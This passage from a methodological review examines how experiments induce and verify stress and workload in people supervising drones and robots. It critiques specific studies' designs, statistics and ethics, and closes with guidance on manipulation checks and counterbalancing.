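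The task may have left students too busy to worry. Average worry on the DSSQ fell from 13.7 before the experiment to 6.0 in the calm trials, when students managed just two drones. Students in the two-hour experiment by Wohleber and colleagues did become more worried with unreliable software, but their mission was deliberately monotonous. An experimenter who wants criticism to cause worry might therefore deliver it during a quiet watch. Criticism could also have changed what students worried about without making them worry more, as Matthews and colleagues suggest.

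Performance differed mostly because of the demands of the task. Students found 84 per cent of the objects they searched for with six drones, compared with 85 per cent in the calm trial beforehand. When criticised, they found 85 per cent, compared with 87 per cent beforehand. They engaged 57 per cent of their assigned targets with six drones and 77 per cent under criticism.

The figure of 70 per cent for targets engaged in the calm trial before criticism may be a misprint. Students engaged 77 per cent in the calm trial before heavy demand, although the settings were identical and the order varied between students. If the 70 per cent is correct, criticism made students engage more targets. However, the three reported test statistics (F = 78, 97 and 85) are close together, as they would be if the six-drone trial were compared with three trials that had similar results.

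The design also limits what the experiment can show about criticism. The messages appeared in the window that told students what to look for, so the students could not ignore that window. Reading the 20 extra messages added work that the calm trials did not have. An experimenter could separate the effect of reading from the effect of criticism by sending neutral messages, such as the time or the wind speed, equally often in a comparison trial. Calm trials were also shorter and always came before the stressful ones, so fatigue may have contributed to the changes. Comparing criticism with heavy demand avoids that problem, because both kinds of trial lasted ten minutes and came early and late equally often.

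Only the experimenter watched the students. False criticism on a screen makes a task uncontrollable by Dickerson and Kemeny's definitions, but it counts as social judgement only if there is also an audience, a recording or a rival. This could help explain why heart rate did not rise. Matthews and colleagues describe the result as a "cognitive" form of stress, without the usual bodily arousal, and argue that such stress matters for military staff who operate drones far from physical danger.

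### Why the same criticism affects people differently

Matthews and colleagues measured each student's reaction to a stressor as the difference between their actual response and the response predicted from the calm trial before it. Students who reacted strongly to one stressor were only slightly more likely to react strongly to the other. The correlations between the two reactions ranged from 0.08 to 0.18 for distress, worry and engagement.

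Personality was related to some of these reactions. Students prone to anxious thoughts worried more than predicted under criticism (r = 0.28), but not reliably more under heavy demand (r = 0.11). Students with more grit (persistence towards long-term goals) were less distressed by heavy demand (r = −0.35), but not reliably less distressed by criticism (r = −0.16). Hardiness, a tendency to feel committed and in control and to welcome challenges, was associated with less distress under both criticism (r = −0.39) and heavy demand (r = −0.25).

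These patterns are tentative. With 68 students, correlations of 0.28 and 0.11 could easily differ by chance, and so could −0.35 and −0.16. The researchers also tested many combinations of traits and responses, which makes some chance findings likely.

Worry could also have opposite effects on effort. Under criticism, students who were more worried set fewer waypoints than less worried students if they tended to worry about their own worrying, but more waypoints if they did not. Averaging across all the students could hide these effects.

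### Adding noise or an evaluator to time pressure

In *Validating Stress Induction for Spaceflight Scenarios*, Nicole, Giguère and colleagues (2026) used OpenMATB to compare types of stressor. They want to build software that recognises stress from wearable sensor data, so that an autonomous system working with a person could take over some tasks before the person becomes overloaded. Such software may fail outside the laboratory if it has learned the signs of only one kind of stressor.

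Nicole and colleagues randomly assigned 120 students and employees of Université Laval in Quebec to three groups of 40. All three groups worked under time pressure, which was the only stressor for the first. The second also heard a distracting noise, and the third had an evaluator present, an idea taken from the Trier test. Everyone did the usual tasks except tracking, which the researchers left out because they feared that too much work would make people give up.

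Participants first looked at a cross on a screen for five minutes. They then did a tutorial, an easy scenario, the stressful scenario and another easy scenario. After each stage, they rated their stress from 0 to 10 and completed the NASA-TLX. A chest strap recorded their heart and breathing rates throughout.

Stress ratings, workload ratings and breathing rate were all higher in the stressful scenario than in any other (p < 0.001). Partial eta squared for the differences between scenarios was 0.46 for stress, 0.57 for workload and 0.23 for breathing. None of the three measures differed reliably between the groups, so there is no sign that the noise or the evaluator made people feel more stressed than time pressure alone. The paper's conclusion that the type of stressor changed subjective responses does not fit these results.

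The exception was heart rate, whose pattern across the scenarios differed modestly between groups (p = 0.004, partial eta squared = 0.06). Only the group with an evaluator had a higher heart rate in the stressful scenario than in both easy ones. When Nicole and colleagues compared the three groups within the stressful scenario, they found no reliable difference in heart rate.

This is some evidence that being watched affects the heart in a way that time pressure does not. It would also fit the drone experiment, where students read criticism on a screen without an audience and their heart rates did not change. But the two experiments used different tasks, and all three groups in the OpenMATB experiment had time pressure, so that experiment did not test social judgement by itself. A fourth group could test this by doing the easy scenario with an evaluator present. Saliva samples would show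 whether the evaluator also raised cortisol, which neither experiment measured.

*Stress and Performance in Human-Robot Space Teleoperation Tasks*, a pilot study by Sam, Natarajan and Gombolay, used noise to create stress. Twenty people remotely controlled a robot arm to dock a model satellite, trace a slot with a metal rod and fold jeans. In some rounds they heard a police siren at 80 decibels through headphones, either alone or with arithmetic questions to answer aloud. Before other rounds they did breathing exercises, meditated or listened to Beethoven.

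Reported stress differed between these conditions only in the satellite task, where the siren with arithmetic was more stressful than the breathing exercises (p = 0.012) or meditation (p = 0.019). The siren alone produced no such difference, which fits the small average effect of noise in the cortisol studies. The arithmetic also added work, so Sam and colleagues proposed a follow-up that would separate extra tasks from stressors that add no work, such as noise and financial penalties.

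### When participants stop believing the feedback

False criticism works only while people believe it. A student who has just found three objects in a row and then reads that she is not meeting expectations may suspect that the messages are scripted, especially if they arrive exactly every 30 seconds. She may then feel amused or annoyed rather than judged. An experimenter can make the criticism more believable by linking it to real mistakes, such as sending it only after a target expires. But people who make more mistakes would receive more criticism, making it hard to separate the effect of criticism from that of ability.

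Suspicion also makes the method hard to repeat, because students talk to each other and anyone who has been debriefed knows what to expect next time. Even without deception, people get used to a stressor. *Assessment of the human response to acute mental stress* (2023) lists novelty among the causes of strong stress responses and notes that many tasks become less stressful with training. An experiment that needs to stress the same supervisor on five different days therefore cannot rely on the same panel or the same insults.

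Before explaining the deception, the experimenter can ask open questions such as "What did you think of the messages?" and record which participants had doubts. Comparing results with and without them shows how much the effect depended on belief. However, excluding all suspicious participants could leave a more trusting or less attentive group, so researchers should report both results.

An experimenter can avoid false feedback by arranging a genuine evaluation. An experienced drone operator could watch the mission, score it against published criteria and tell the participant the true result. Skilled participants would receive less criticism than unskilled ones, but everyone would know that an expert was watching. Participants who think they can do well may see the evaluation as a challenge rather than a threat.

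### Consent, stopping and debriefing

Making people feel incompetent can hurt them, so experimenters need safeguards before, during and after the session. Matthews and colleagues excluded students who were taking psychoactive medication or who reported current or recent treatment for an emotional disorder or stress-related condition. These exclusions protect people who might react badly, but the results may therefore underestimate how strongly some people respond.

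Informed consent is difficult when the method depends on surprise. Telling people that the criticism is false would ruin the induction, but they can't judge the risk if they are told nothing. A reasonable compromise is to warn them that parts of the session may be stressful, without revealing which parts or why. Nicole and colleagues gave participants a general description and obtained consent at the start, then explained the full purpose and asked for consent again. The second request lets people who feel misled refuse to let the researchers use their data.

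Participants also need to be able to stop at any time without giving a reason or losing their pay or course credit. The Trier test makes this right harder to use, because the panel responds to silence by telling the participant to continue. The experimenter should explain beforehand that these instructions are part of the task and agree with the participant on a phrase that ends the test immediately. In a drone mission, an on-screen stop button would serve the same purpose. Researchers should report how many people stop in each condition, because a stressor looks milder than it was when the most distressed participants leave.

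In the debriefing, the experimenter explains what was false and why the study needed it. After the drone experiment, for instance, a student should learn that the messages followed a script and had nothing to do with her flying. Showing her the script may be more convincing than telling her, because after ten minutes of reading that she is failing, she may take reassurance as politeness. The experimenter should also check how she feels before she leaves and give her someone to contact if the distress returns.

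## Mission games that combine several demands

Real missions usually strain a supervisor in several ways at once. A drone search, for example, may combine multiple tasks, short deadlines, uncertain information and an impatient commander. Some researchers reproduce these combinations with mission games, which are simulated missions with goals, scores and failures.

### What a game adds to a task battery

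In MATB, a script sets when each gauge fails and each radio call arrives. A person who misses a fault gets the same events in the next minute as everyone else. Earlier mistakes carry over mainly in the fuel task, where a low tank stays low until the person corrects it.

A mission game has one overall goal, such as putting out fires, and a score that measures progress towards it. Resources run out, and early actions change what happens later. A player who neglects the water tank in the second minute may have no water for a fire in the fifth. Players therefore have a reason to plan ahead and to care how the mission ends. Frederiksen's two-minute induction looks like a game but lacks these features. It keeps no score, and squeezing late in the first minute does not make the second minute harder.

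Mission games reduce experimental control because players choose their own strategies. Suppose one player fills the water tank before going near a fire, while another heads straight for the fire and fills the tank only when it runs dry. The first player has a dull two minutes followed by a steady mission, and the second has an exciting start followed by a scramble. By the fifth minute they face different demands, although the experimenter set up both missions identically. If the first player reports a lower workload, she may have more capacity, or she may have played more cautiously.

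Researchers can partly correct for this by using the game's own records to work out what each player faced. *Measuring Cognitive Load Using In-Game Metrics of a Serious Simulation Game* (Sevcenko, Ninaus and colleagues, 2021) looked for measures of mental load in the records of a time-critical game. It started from the psychologist Pierre Barrouillet's theory that mental load depends on both a task's complexity and how much of the available time it occupies. For a firefighting game, a simple measure of this kind would be the number of seconds in each minute when a fire and a leak both needed attention.

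Experimenters can also add demands to a task battery while keeping control of the schedule. *Physiological activation regimes reveal distinct autonomic mechanisms underlying operational performance* (2026) did this with AeroStim. Its screen has eight modules, including the MATB tasks, a memory task and two tests in which people have to ignore conflicting information. Experimenters can add time pressure, noise and interference between tasks, and the program records the time of every event and response.

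### The Firefighter Robot Game

In *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* (2020), Chanel, Roy and colleagues had 18 students at an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse fight fires with a simulated robot. Trees in a virtual forest catch fire at random, and the score is the number of fires put out in ten minutes.

In autonomous mode, the robot drives to the nearest fire, sprays it, and goes to refill its water or recharge its battery when necessary. In manual mode, the player drives with the arrow keys and sprays with the space bar. In both modes, the player also has to keep an external water tank filled. The tap must be in the middle to fill the tank, but it tends to slide away, so the player has to keep moving it back and opening it for a few seconds at a time.

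| Element | What the player has to do | Main kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Reach and spray them in manual mode, wherever they break out | Multitasking, uncertainty |
| External tank | Centre the tap and open it | Multitasking |
| Leaks | Notice and repair them at unpredictable times | Multitasking, uncertainty |
| Robot's own water | Refill at a blue square, which works only if the external tank has water | Multitasking |
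| Battery | Reach a red square before the charge runs out, or the mission ends | Time pressure |
| Temperature | Keep the robot from overheating near flames, which can also end the mission | Time pressure |
| Countdown | Put out as many fires as possible before it reaches zero | Time pressure |
| Automation mode | Notice who is currently driving | Uncertainty |

Every ten seconds, the program chose the mode at random, with equal probability. A mode therefore lasted 20 seconds on average, and a full mission had about 30 changes. A player who had just taken over had a 1 in 32 chance of keeping control for a whole minute, because the next five draws all had to be manual.

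Chanel and colleagues switched modes at random so that the mode would not depend on how the mission was going. If the robot took over only when players were struggling, autonomous mode would coincide with trouble and look worse than it was. But constant switching adds work, because players have to keep checking whether they or the robot have control. It is also unlike most real automation, which does not switch control at random every few seconds.

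After a training mission, each student played four missions of up to ten minutes. Before each one, they looked at a cross for a minute while the researchers measured their resting heart activity. They completed the NASA-TLX after each mission. Sleepiness ratings did not change reliably over the session.

### High-scoring and low-scoring missions

Across the 72 missions, higher workload ratings went with lower scores (rank correlation −0.42, p < 0.001). Overload may have lowered the scores, but a bad result may also have made the mission seem harder afterwards. The NASA-TLX includes a scale for lack of success, so a poor score can raise the workload rating directly. Each student played four missions, so the data contain less independent information than missions from 72 different people would.

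Chanel and colleagues divided the missions into two groups at the median score, so the same student could have missions in both groups. In high-scoring missions, players put out more fires by hand than the robot did in autonomous mode (p < 0.001). In low-scoring missions, the robot put out more (p = 0.05). The researchers suggest that an adaptive system should leave control with people who are doing well and take over from those who are not.

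The grouping may have produced much of this pattern. A mission's total score includes the fires put out in both modes. If manual results vary more than the robot's, sorting missions by total score mostly sorts them by manual score. The high-scoring group will then contain missions with unusually good driving or fires that happened to break out nearby, and the low-scoring group will contain missions with unusually poor driving or distant fires. Grouping people by their first two missions and comparing the modes in their last two would be fairer.

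Some low scores also had little to do with slow firefighting. The researchers divided the missions into ten-second windows and analysed 2,132 windows from 36 high-scoring missions and 1,459 from 36 low-scoring ones. That averages nearly the full ten minutes per high-scoring mission, but less than seven minutes per low-scoring one. Chanel and colleagues confirm that some low-scoring missions ended early, for instance because the battery was empty. A player who fought fires quickly but forgot the battery could therefore get the same score as one who managed the battery well but fought fires slowly.

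In low-scoring missions, players pressed the steering keys more often while the robot was driving itself (p < 0.01) and less often when they were supposed to drive (p < 0.001). They also looked at the external tank more often in manual mode. Chanel and colleagues call this mode error, in which a person acts as if the automation were in a different mode. But the mode changed about every 20 seconds, so players may have made some of the wrong key presses only because they noticed a change a second or two late.

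Heart rate was higher and heart rate variability lower in high-scoring missions than in low-scoring ones. Variability rose with rated workload (rank correlation 0.42, p = 0.001), although it usually falls under load. Chanel and colleagues suggest that players in the low-scoring missions had disengaged. A warning system that treats low variability as a sign of overload would go off more often in high-scoring missions than in low-scoring ones.

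### Which element caused the load?

Chanel and colleagues varied only the automation mode, so they can compare key presses, gaze and heart activity between manual and autonomous periods. But every mission had fires, leaks, a battery and a countdown, so the experiment cannot show how much each of these contributed. Participants rated workload once for a whole mission, which was split about evenly between the two modes, so the ratings cannot show which mode had the higher workload. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks' complexity limits what they can isolate.

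Testing every combination of leaks, battery, countdown and mode changes would take 2⁴ = 16 versions of the game, or 160 minutes of play per person, not counting breaks. It would be more practical to test five versions, the full game and four that each leave out one element. Comparing the full game with the version without a countdown would show what the countdown adds when everything else is present, but not what it does by itself.

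Steinrücke, Veldkamp and De Jong (2019), in *Determining the effect of stress on analytical skills performance*, compared two conditions of the Mayor Game, in which players make decisions during a crisis. One condition was paced, with changes in the game meant to cause stress, and the other was not. Any difference between the conditions can be attributed to the pacing, although the pacing may itself combine several changes.

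### Predicting a score is not detecting stress

Chanel and colleagues also trained software to decide whether a ten-second window came from a high-scoring or a low-scoring mission. With heart, gaze and key-press data together, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for the two groups) was 74 per cent. Always answering "high-scoring" would be right for 59 per cent of the windows but would give a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent. Without key presses, the best result was 72 per cent, and without either heart or gaze data it was 68 per cent.

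This software predicts a score, and nobody recorded whether the player was stressed during any particular ten seconds. A calm player who drives badly gets the same label as a panicking one, and a relaxed first minute counts as low-scoring if the battery runs out in the sixth. Key presses also affect the score, since a player who never steers in manual mode will put out few fires. The researchers present their work as performance prediction, so the 74 per cent is not evidence that a computer can recognise stress.

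The figure may also be too high for new players. Chanel and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the windows into five parts and tests the software on each part after training it on the other four. As they describe it, windows from the same mission could fall into different parts. The software could therefore have trained on the ten seconds just before and just after a test window, both with the same label as that window. It might have learned to recognise a particular player on a particular mission.

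### A search-and-rescue mission with two levels of load

*Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (Singh, Chanel and Roy, 2021) studied fourteen volunteers who flew a simulated aircraft on three screens and used a program on a fourth to help three drones. They did four eight-minute missions that alternated between low and high load; some people started with low load and others with high. In the one-minute breaks, they rated their workload with the Instantaneous Self Assessment, here a slider scored from 0 to 100.

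The volunteers had to answer the drones' requests to look for a person in nine pictures, follow spoken instructions to fly in a new direction while avoiding restricted zones, and remember a channel number for one or two drones and type it in. Not all of this changed between the conditions:

| Part of the mission | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in the team | Three | Three |
| Picture requests | One every 21 to 24 seconds | The same |
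| Spoken instructions | One every 80 to 82 seconds | The same |
| Channel numbers to enter | One, always the heading plus 100 | Two, both random |
| Restricted zones | Far from the aircraft's path | Close to the path |
| Turns | Gentler | Sharper |

If the new heading was 120 degrees, a volunteer in the low-load condition knew that the channel number was 220 and had to remember only the heading. In the high-load condition, she might have to remember three numbers, such as 120, 347 and 815. The high-load condition also made flying harder, so the results cannot separate the effect of memory load from that of flying difficulty. They also don't show what happens when someone supervises more drones.

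Ratings of workload rose at high load (p < 0.05), reactions slowed, and scores fell for both flying (p < 0.001) and channel numbers (p < 0.01). These results support the claim that the missions produced two levels of workload, but the flying score is hard to interpret. Every half second, the volunteer earned points according to how far the aircraft was from the required heading:

Points = 1 ÷ (20 × √(2π)) × e^(−error² ÷ (2 × 20²))

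where the error is in degrees. Perfect flying earns about 0.02 points each half second, or about 3.2 points in the 80 seconds between instructions. The penalty for entering a restricted zone was 0.5 points for every 50 milliseconds, which is 10 points a second. If Singh and colleagues applied these figures as printed, a third of a second in a zone cancelled 80 seconds of perfect flying. The zones were closer to the path at high load, so an equally small mistake was more likely to be expensive. Sharper turns also lower the score, because even an excellent pilot needs longer to reach the new heading.

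At high load, heart rate also rose (p < 0.001), heart rate variability fell (p < 0.05) and pupils widened (p < 0.01). People looked at more places, each for a shorter time, and spent longer looking at the middle flight screen and the panel that showed the restricted zones. Power in the fast beta and gamma bands of the EEG rose, but the expected fall in alpha power was not reliable. Singh and colleagues removed only eye-related interference from the EEG and concede that other interference may have affected gamma. Extra work with the joystick might explain part of the rise in heart rate.

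Volunteers used different strategies here too. Some translated the English instructions into their own language to memorise them, which added a step. The researchers realised this only afterwards and had not recorded who did it. Volunteers could also choose whether to turn the aircraft or enter the channel numbers first, although the instructions gave flying a higher priority. Those who turned first had to remember the numbers for longer, while those who typed first lost flying points. The researchers could have compared people who played in the same way if they had asked about strategy after each mission and recorded the order of actions.

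### Training on one part of a session and testing on another

Singh and colleagues trained software to tell low load from high load in six-second windows. They tested it in four ways:

| Training data | Test data | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Windows from all four of a person's missions, chosen at random | The same person's other windows | 74.8% |
| A person's first two missions | The same person's last two missions | 59.6% |
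| Eleven people | Two other people | 57.4% |
| Eleven people, plus the first two missions of two others | The last two missions of those two others | 59.8% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

The drop from 74.8 to 59.6 per cent was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Bodily signals drift during a session as people tire, settle into their seats or get used to the task, and as electrodes make better or worse contact with the skin. Neighbouring windows therefore resemble each other for reasons unrelated to workload. When the training data include windows from every mission, the software can learn to recognise each mission, which is enough to identify the load level because each mission has only one.

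In an invented example, a volunteer's average heart rate is 70 beats per minute in the first mission (low load), 76 in the second (high), 78 in the third (low) and 74 in the fourth (high). Software that trains on windows from all four missions can learn that rates near 70 and 78 mean low load, while rates near 74 and 76 mean high load. This rule works well on the remaining windows but doesn't capture a general relationship between heart rate and workload. Software that trains only on the first two missions will probably learn that anything above 73 means high load. It will then label both later missions as high load, which is correct only for the fourth.

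A real monitoring system would have to learn from earlier data and work on later data, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Heart signals held up best when the researchers split the data by time. They suggest this is because they used only two heart measures, compared with 60 EEG measures and 16 eye measures. Another possible reason is that they subtracted each person's most recent resting value from the heart measures, which removes some of the drift.

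Drift may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests also used different amounts of training data. Each mission has 80 windows. In the mixed test, the software trained on 90 per cent of all 320 windows, or 288. In the test that separated the data by time, it trained on two-thirds of two missions, or about 107 windows. Repeating the mixed test with only 107 training windows would show how much of the drop came from the smaller training set.

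The 59.8 per cent accuracy came from a test in which the software had already trained on the first low-load and first high-load mission of the two people it was tested on. Accuracy was 57.4 per cent for people whose data it had never seen. The difference was not reliable, so the experiment does not show that a short calibration with each new person helps.

At 59.8 per cent accuracy, the software would mislabel about 32 of the 80 windows in a mission. If it took tasks away from a supervisor whenever it detected high load, it would often do so at the wrong time. Accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. If that figure describes the spread across the 13 people in this analysis, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from about 49 to 71 per cent, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Singh and colleagues count the result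 as above chance, but their threshold accounts only for the number of windows, not for differences between people.

Even these figures may be slightly inflated. They are the best of 49 combinations of signals and types of software, and the best of many results tends to be partly due to chance. Before testing the software, the researchers also selected the measures that differed reliably between low and high load. If they used everyone's complete data to do this, the test data influenced the selection. A stricter test would use only the training data to select the measures and the type of software, and then use the test data once.

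### A game that responds to the player's body

*GASICA* (Van der Vijgh, Beun and colleagues, 2014) describes a game that measures the player's heart rate, heart rate variability, blood pressure and skin conductance, and adjusts its stressors in response. The aim is to bring the player to a stress level chosen by a researcher or therapist.

The player guides a child through the house and garden of the child's uncle, an inventor who needs his lost notes. The child wears one of the uncle's inventions, a heavy suit with a radio and a display. The suit malfunctions, so it may show disturbing pictures, play tense music, change the volume, switch the point of view or stop the child from moving in one direction. The uncle can also demand the notes before a countdown ends. Because the story gives a reason for each change, players are less likely to suspect that the program is reacting to them. A drone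 mission could use a faulty control station in the same way.

The program first measures the player at rest. During the game, it calculates how far each signal has moved from its resting average, in standard deviations, and combines the results:

Change in one signal = (current average − resting average) ÷ resting standard deviation

Overall state = sum of (change × weight) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose a player's heart rate rises from 70 to 78 with a resting standard deviation of 4, a change of +2 standard deviations. Her skin conductance rises by one standard deviation, and her heart rate variability falls from 50 to 35 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 10, a change of −1.5. With equal weights, her overall state is (2 + 1 − 1.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5. But a fall in variability is supposed to indicate stress, so it should raise the total. Reversing its sign gives (2 + 1 + 1.5) ÷ 3 = 1.5. Van der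 Vijgh and colleagues do not mention this reversal, and anyone who uses their formula would need to make it.

The program then presents a fixed series of changes while the player searches a maze in the garden, and records how she reacts to each stressor. In the house, it uses these responses to choose what to do next. If her state is 1.0 and the target is 1.5, and a countdown usually adds 0.4 while a blocked key adds 0.9, it starts the countdown, because 1.4 is closer to the target than 1.9.

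The 2014 paper describes the game's design but reports no results. When the developers later tested the game, it produced bodily stress responses, but the models fitted to each player correctly predicted only about 20 per cent of them. The developers judged this too few to control a player's state properly.

Even with perfect control, it would be circular to use the heart and skin signals as proof that the player is stressed. The program raises or lowers its stressors until those signals reach the target, so they would show only that the program reached its target. Excitement at finding a note could raise heart rate and skin conductance just as fear does, and the program would count it as stress. Van der Vijgh and colleagues define the stress state, for the purposes of the game, as the sum of the bodily responses, so a player with strong responses is stressed by definition.

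They recognise that stress and arousal differ, and argue that the game produces stress because it uses unpleasant stimuli. Such stimuli are a reason to expect stress, but some players may find a malfunctioning suit funny. Their planned validation included a control group, cortisol measurements and more questions about the players' feelings. The game does not respond to the cortisol measurements or the players' answers, so these could show whether it had reached its bodily target without making the player feel stressed. The control group would show how much of the response came from ordinary play, such as pressing keys.

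Nikita and colleagues at the National Technical University of Athens avoided this circularity in another way. They set each player's threshold for heart rate variability during a separate Stroop task, in which people typically name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. The software then used the threshold to classify moments in a biofeedback game as calm or stressed, and the researchers compared these classifications with the players' post-game ratings of their own stress. The researchers excluded three of the 14 participants. The ratings are independent of the heart signal, but they depend on memory. The threshold may still reflect mental effort rather than stress, because the Stroop task is difficult but not especially threatening.

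An adaptive game also gives each player different stressors. A player with strong responses may hear only soft music, while another gets loud noise, disturbing pictures and blocked keys. Differences in their performance could then come from the stressors as well as the players. One solution is to pair each player with a second person who receives the same sequence of stressors, however that person responds. If the adaptation works, the first player should stay closer to the target than the second.

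Measuring more than bodily responses is useful even in games that do not adapt. Porter and Goolkasian (2019), in *Video Games and Stress*, note that studies of games and stress have not typically measured all the important signs, including whether players feel threatened or challenged. *Evoking stress reactivity in virtual reality*, a meta-analysis, found moderate rises from baseline to peak in cortisol (0.56), heart rate (0.68) and skin response (0.59) in simulated environments. But one common measure of heart rate variability showed no effect, which is a further reason not to let a single signal control a game.

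### Mission games from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have moved from single robots to groups. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a group of robots with the help of a language model. Heart rate and skin response rose together at critical moments, such as when a resource was unavailable and the volunteer had to send robots to look for an alternative. The researchers attribute this to the stress of handling unexpected events, but these moments also required more thinking and more commands. The volunteers completed the NASA-TLX only after the experiment, so their ratings cannot show how they felt at each peak.

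*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) used a digital twin, a virtual copy of an environment, in which several people operated several robots. Participants completed the NASA-TLX after each condition, while cameras and sensors recorded their blinks, skin conductance and the temperature of the nose, forehead and area around the eyes. Teams have an additional strategy, because one operator can take over another's work without saying so. The team's score may then stay the same while one member's workload doubles, so researchers need to record which tasks each person did.

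The researchers describe their synchronised recordings as the "ground truth" for later models of workload. For the bodily signals, this raises the same difficulty as in GASICA, because a warmer forehead or a skin response can serve as a correct answer for training software only if other evidence shows that it reflects workload in this task.

*MultiPhysio-HRC* (2025) combined games with physical work. On the first day of a two-day protocol, participants rested and then played computer games designed to increase mental load and stress. A ticking clock hurried them during most of the tasks, and a buzzer sounded after mistakes. In a virtual-reality game, they walked along a bench suspended from the top of a building. Participants also did manual work and worked with a robot, and their tasks included taking apart a battery. Because the study recorded the same people in both settings, researchers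 can train software on the game data and test it on data from the practical work.

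## Checking that a method produced the intended state

Participants may stay calm during a mission that the experimenter has labeled "high stress". A manipulation check can detect this by measuring the state that the method should change. In a full check, the experimenter tests whether the demand changed, whether ratings and bodily signals changed with it, whether more demand produced more response, whether the state subsided afterwards, whether the effect repeats, and whether other states stayed the same. It is best to run these tests in order, because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret. For example, if the demand never changed, steady ratings are no reason to doubt the questionnaire.

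### From demand to response

Researchers can check the program's log to see whether the demand changed. Participants can alter the demand themselves, for example by losing two of their six drones early in the mission, so researchers should report how many events each person received and how long each condition lasted.

Ratings and signals need a baseline, and a bad one can reverse the result. *Measurement of Mental Workload in Clinical Medicine* describes a person whose heart rate was high during the normal phase of a simulation, in anticipation of a problem, and fell towards normal when the problem came. A researcher who compared only those two phases might conclude that the emergency had calmed the person. A second resting period at the end of the session, when participants know that nothing more is coming, would help to show that the person's heart rate was already raised in the normal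 phase.

Signals can also change for physical reasons. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* cites an experiment in which heart rate rose because people were squatting rather than thinking harder. In a drone experiment, the fairest comparison is with a condition that requires the same key presses and joystick movements but easier decisions.

*Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field, lists four common criteria for judging a measure. A sensitive measure changes when demand changes, and a diagnostic one also shows what caused the change. A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated, and a valid one measures workload itself. Heart rate could be sensitive but not diagnostic if it rose by ten beats a minute both when a supervisor had to supervise more drones and when someone criticised her.

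Participants can see that they have six drones rather than two, and may give a higher rating because they think the experimenter expects it. Hiding the level from them helps when the difference is subtle, such as a faster rate of gauge failures, but they will notice four extra drones. Ratings are more convincing when they agree with a measure that is harder to adjust on purpose, such as reaction time to a faint light.

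A dose-response check tests whether more demand produces more response, and it needs at least three levels of demand. Workload ratings of 30, 50 and 70 for two, four and six drones would suggest that each step added load. Ratings of 30, 60 and 60 would suggest that people had reached their limit at four drones or had stopped attending to some of the six. An experimenter who tested only two and six drones would see a rise of 40 points in the first case and 30 in the second, and could not tell whether the ratings had leveled off after four drones.

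### The order of conditions

Most of these comparisons put each participant through several conditions, so the order matters. Suppose that going from two drones to six raises workload ratings by 20 points, and that tiredness adds 5 points to whichever condition comes second. The experiment will show a difference of 25 points if everyone starts with two drones, but only 15 if everyone starts with six. Practice has the opposite effect, because it makes the second condition feel easier.

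Counterbalancing means giving participants the conditions in different orders, so that each condition comes early and late equally often. If half of them start with two drones and half with six, the average difference is (25 + 15) ÷ 2 = 20 points, the true figure. Three conditions have six possible orders. Assigning orders at random comes close to this balance in a large group, but with 20 people, one order might come up six times and another not at all.

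A fixed order is especially misleading in a dose-response check. If everyone completes the low, medium and high load blocks in that order and tiredness adds 5 points per block, ratings rise by 5 points at each step even if load has no effect. Singh and colleagues alternated low and high load in their search-and-rescue missions, which makes it less likely that tiredness will be mistaken for an effect of load, because steadily growing tiredness would not rise and fall with the load.

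Counterbalancing removes an after-effect only if it is equally strong in both orders. Suppose the true difference between supervising two drones and six is 20 points, and tiredness adds 5 points to the second condition after two drones but 15 after six. People who start with two drones show a difference of 20 + 5 = 25 points, while people who start with six show 20 − 15 = 5. The average is 15 points instead of 20. An experimenter can check for unequal after-effects by comparing only the first condition each person did, since no earlier condition could have affected it. This check uses only half of the data and compares different people, so it needs a larger sample.

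### Recovery and repetition

The state should subside when the stressor ends. In Frederiksen's two-minute induction, rated arousal fell again in the second calm condition. A signal that rises and then stays high may have been drifting, perhaps because the room was getting warmer or an electrode was coming loose. How long to wait for recovery depends on the measure. Heart rate can settle within minutes, while cortisol may still be rising 20 minutes after a stressor began. Falling ratings are limited evidence of recovery, because an easy task feels easier after a hard one.

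A second session shows whether the average effect recurs and whether the same people respond strongly each time. Suppose supervising six drones raises Ana's workload rating by 30 points and Ben's by 10 on Monday, then Ana's by 10 and Ben's by 30 on Thursday. The average rise is 20 points on both days, so the method would be good enough for comparing two control displays across a group, but not for finding out whether Ana or Ben copes better with six drones.

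Repeating the experiment with new people in another laboratory is a harder test because it shows whether the effect depended on something the original team never described.

### Changing one state and not another

The last check is for discriminant validity, which is evidence that a method or measure separates the intended state from other states. An experimenter who claims to have produced stress should show that workload did not rise as well, or that it rose too little to explain her results.

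A two-by-two design can test this by varying demand and a stressor separately. In this example, demand is the number of drones, two or six, and the stressor is an expert who silently watches the mission or is absent. The ratings below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| | No observer | Observer present |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones | Workload 30, stress 20 | Workload 32, stress 50 |
| Six drones | Workload 65, stress 23 | Workload 67, stress 53 |

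To find the effect of demand, the experimenter subtracts the average for two drones from the average for six. For workload, the difference is (65 + 67) ÷ 2 − (30 + 32) ÷ 2 = 35 points. For stress, it is (23 + 53) ÷ 2 − (20 + 50) ÷ 2 = 3 points. By the same calculation, the observer's presence raises stress by 30 points and workload by 2. The experimenter can therefore raise either state and leave the other almost unchanged.

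The result would be much less useful if the observer also raised workload by 20 points, because either stress or workload could then explain worse flying under observation. The design also lets researchers check whether an observer adds more stress when people are busy. If stress with six drones and an observer were 80 instead of 53, the observer would add 57 points with six drones but only 30 with two.

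Finding "no reliable difference" in the state that should stay the same does not show that it did, because a small experiment could miss a real change. If the two-point rise in workload had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −8 to 12, the data would be consistent with a rise of 12 points. It is better to decide beforehand which differences are negligible, such as those under 5 points, and to claim that workload stayed the same only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5.

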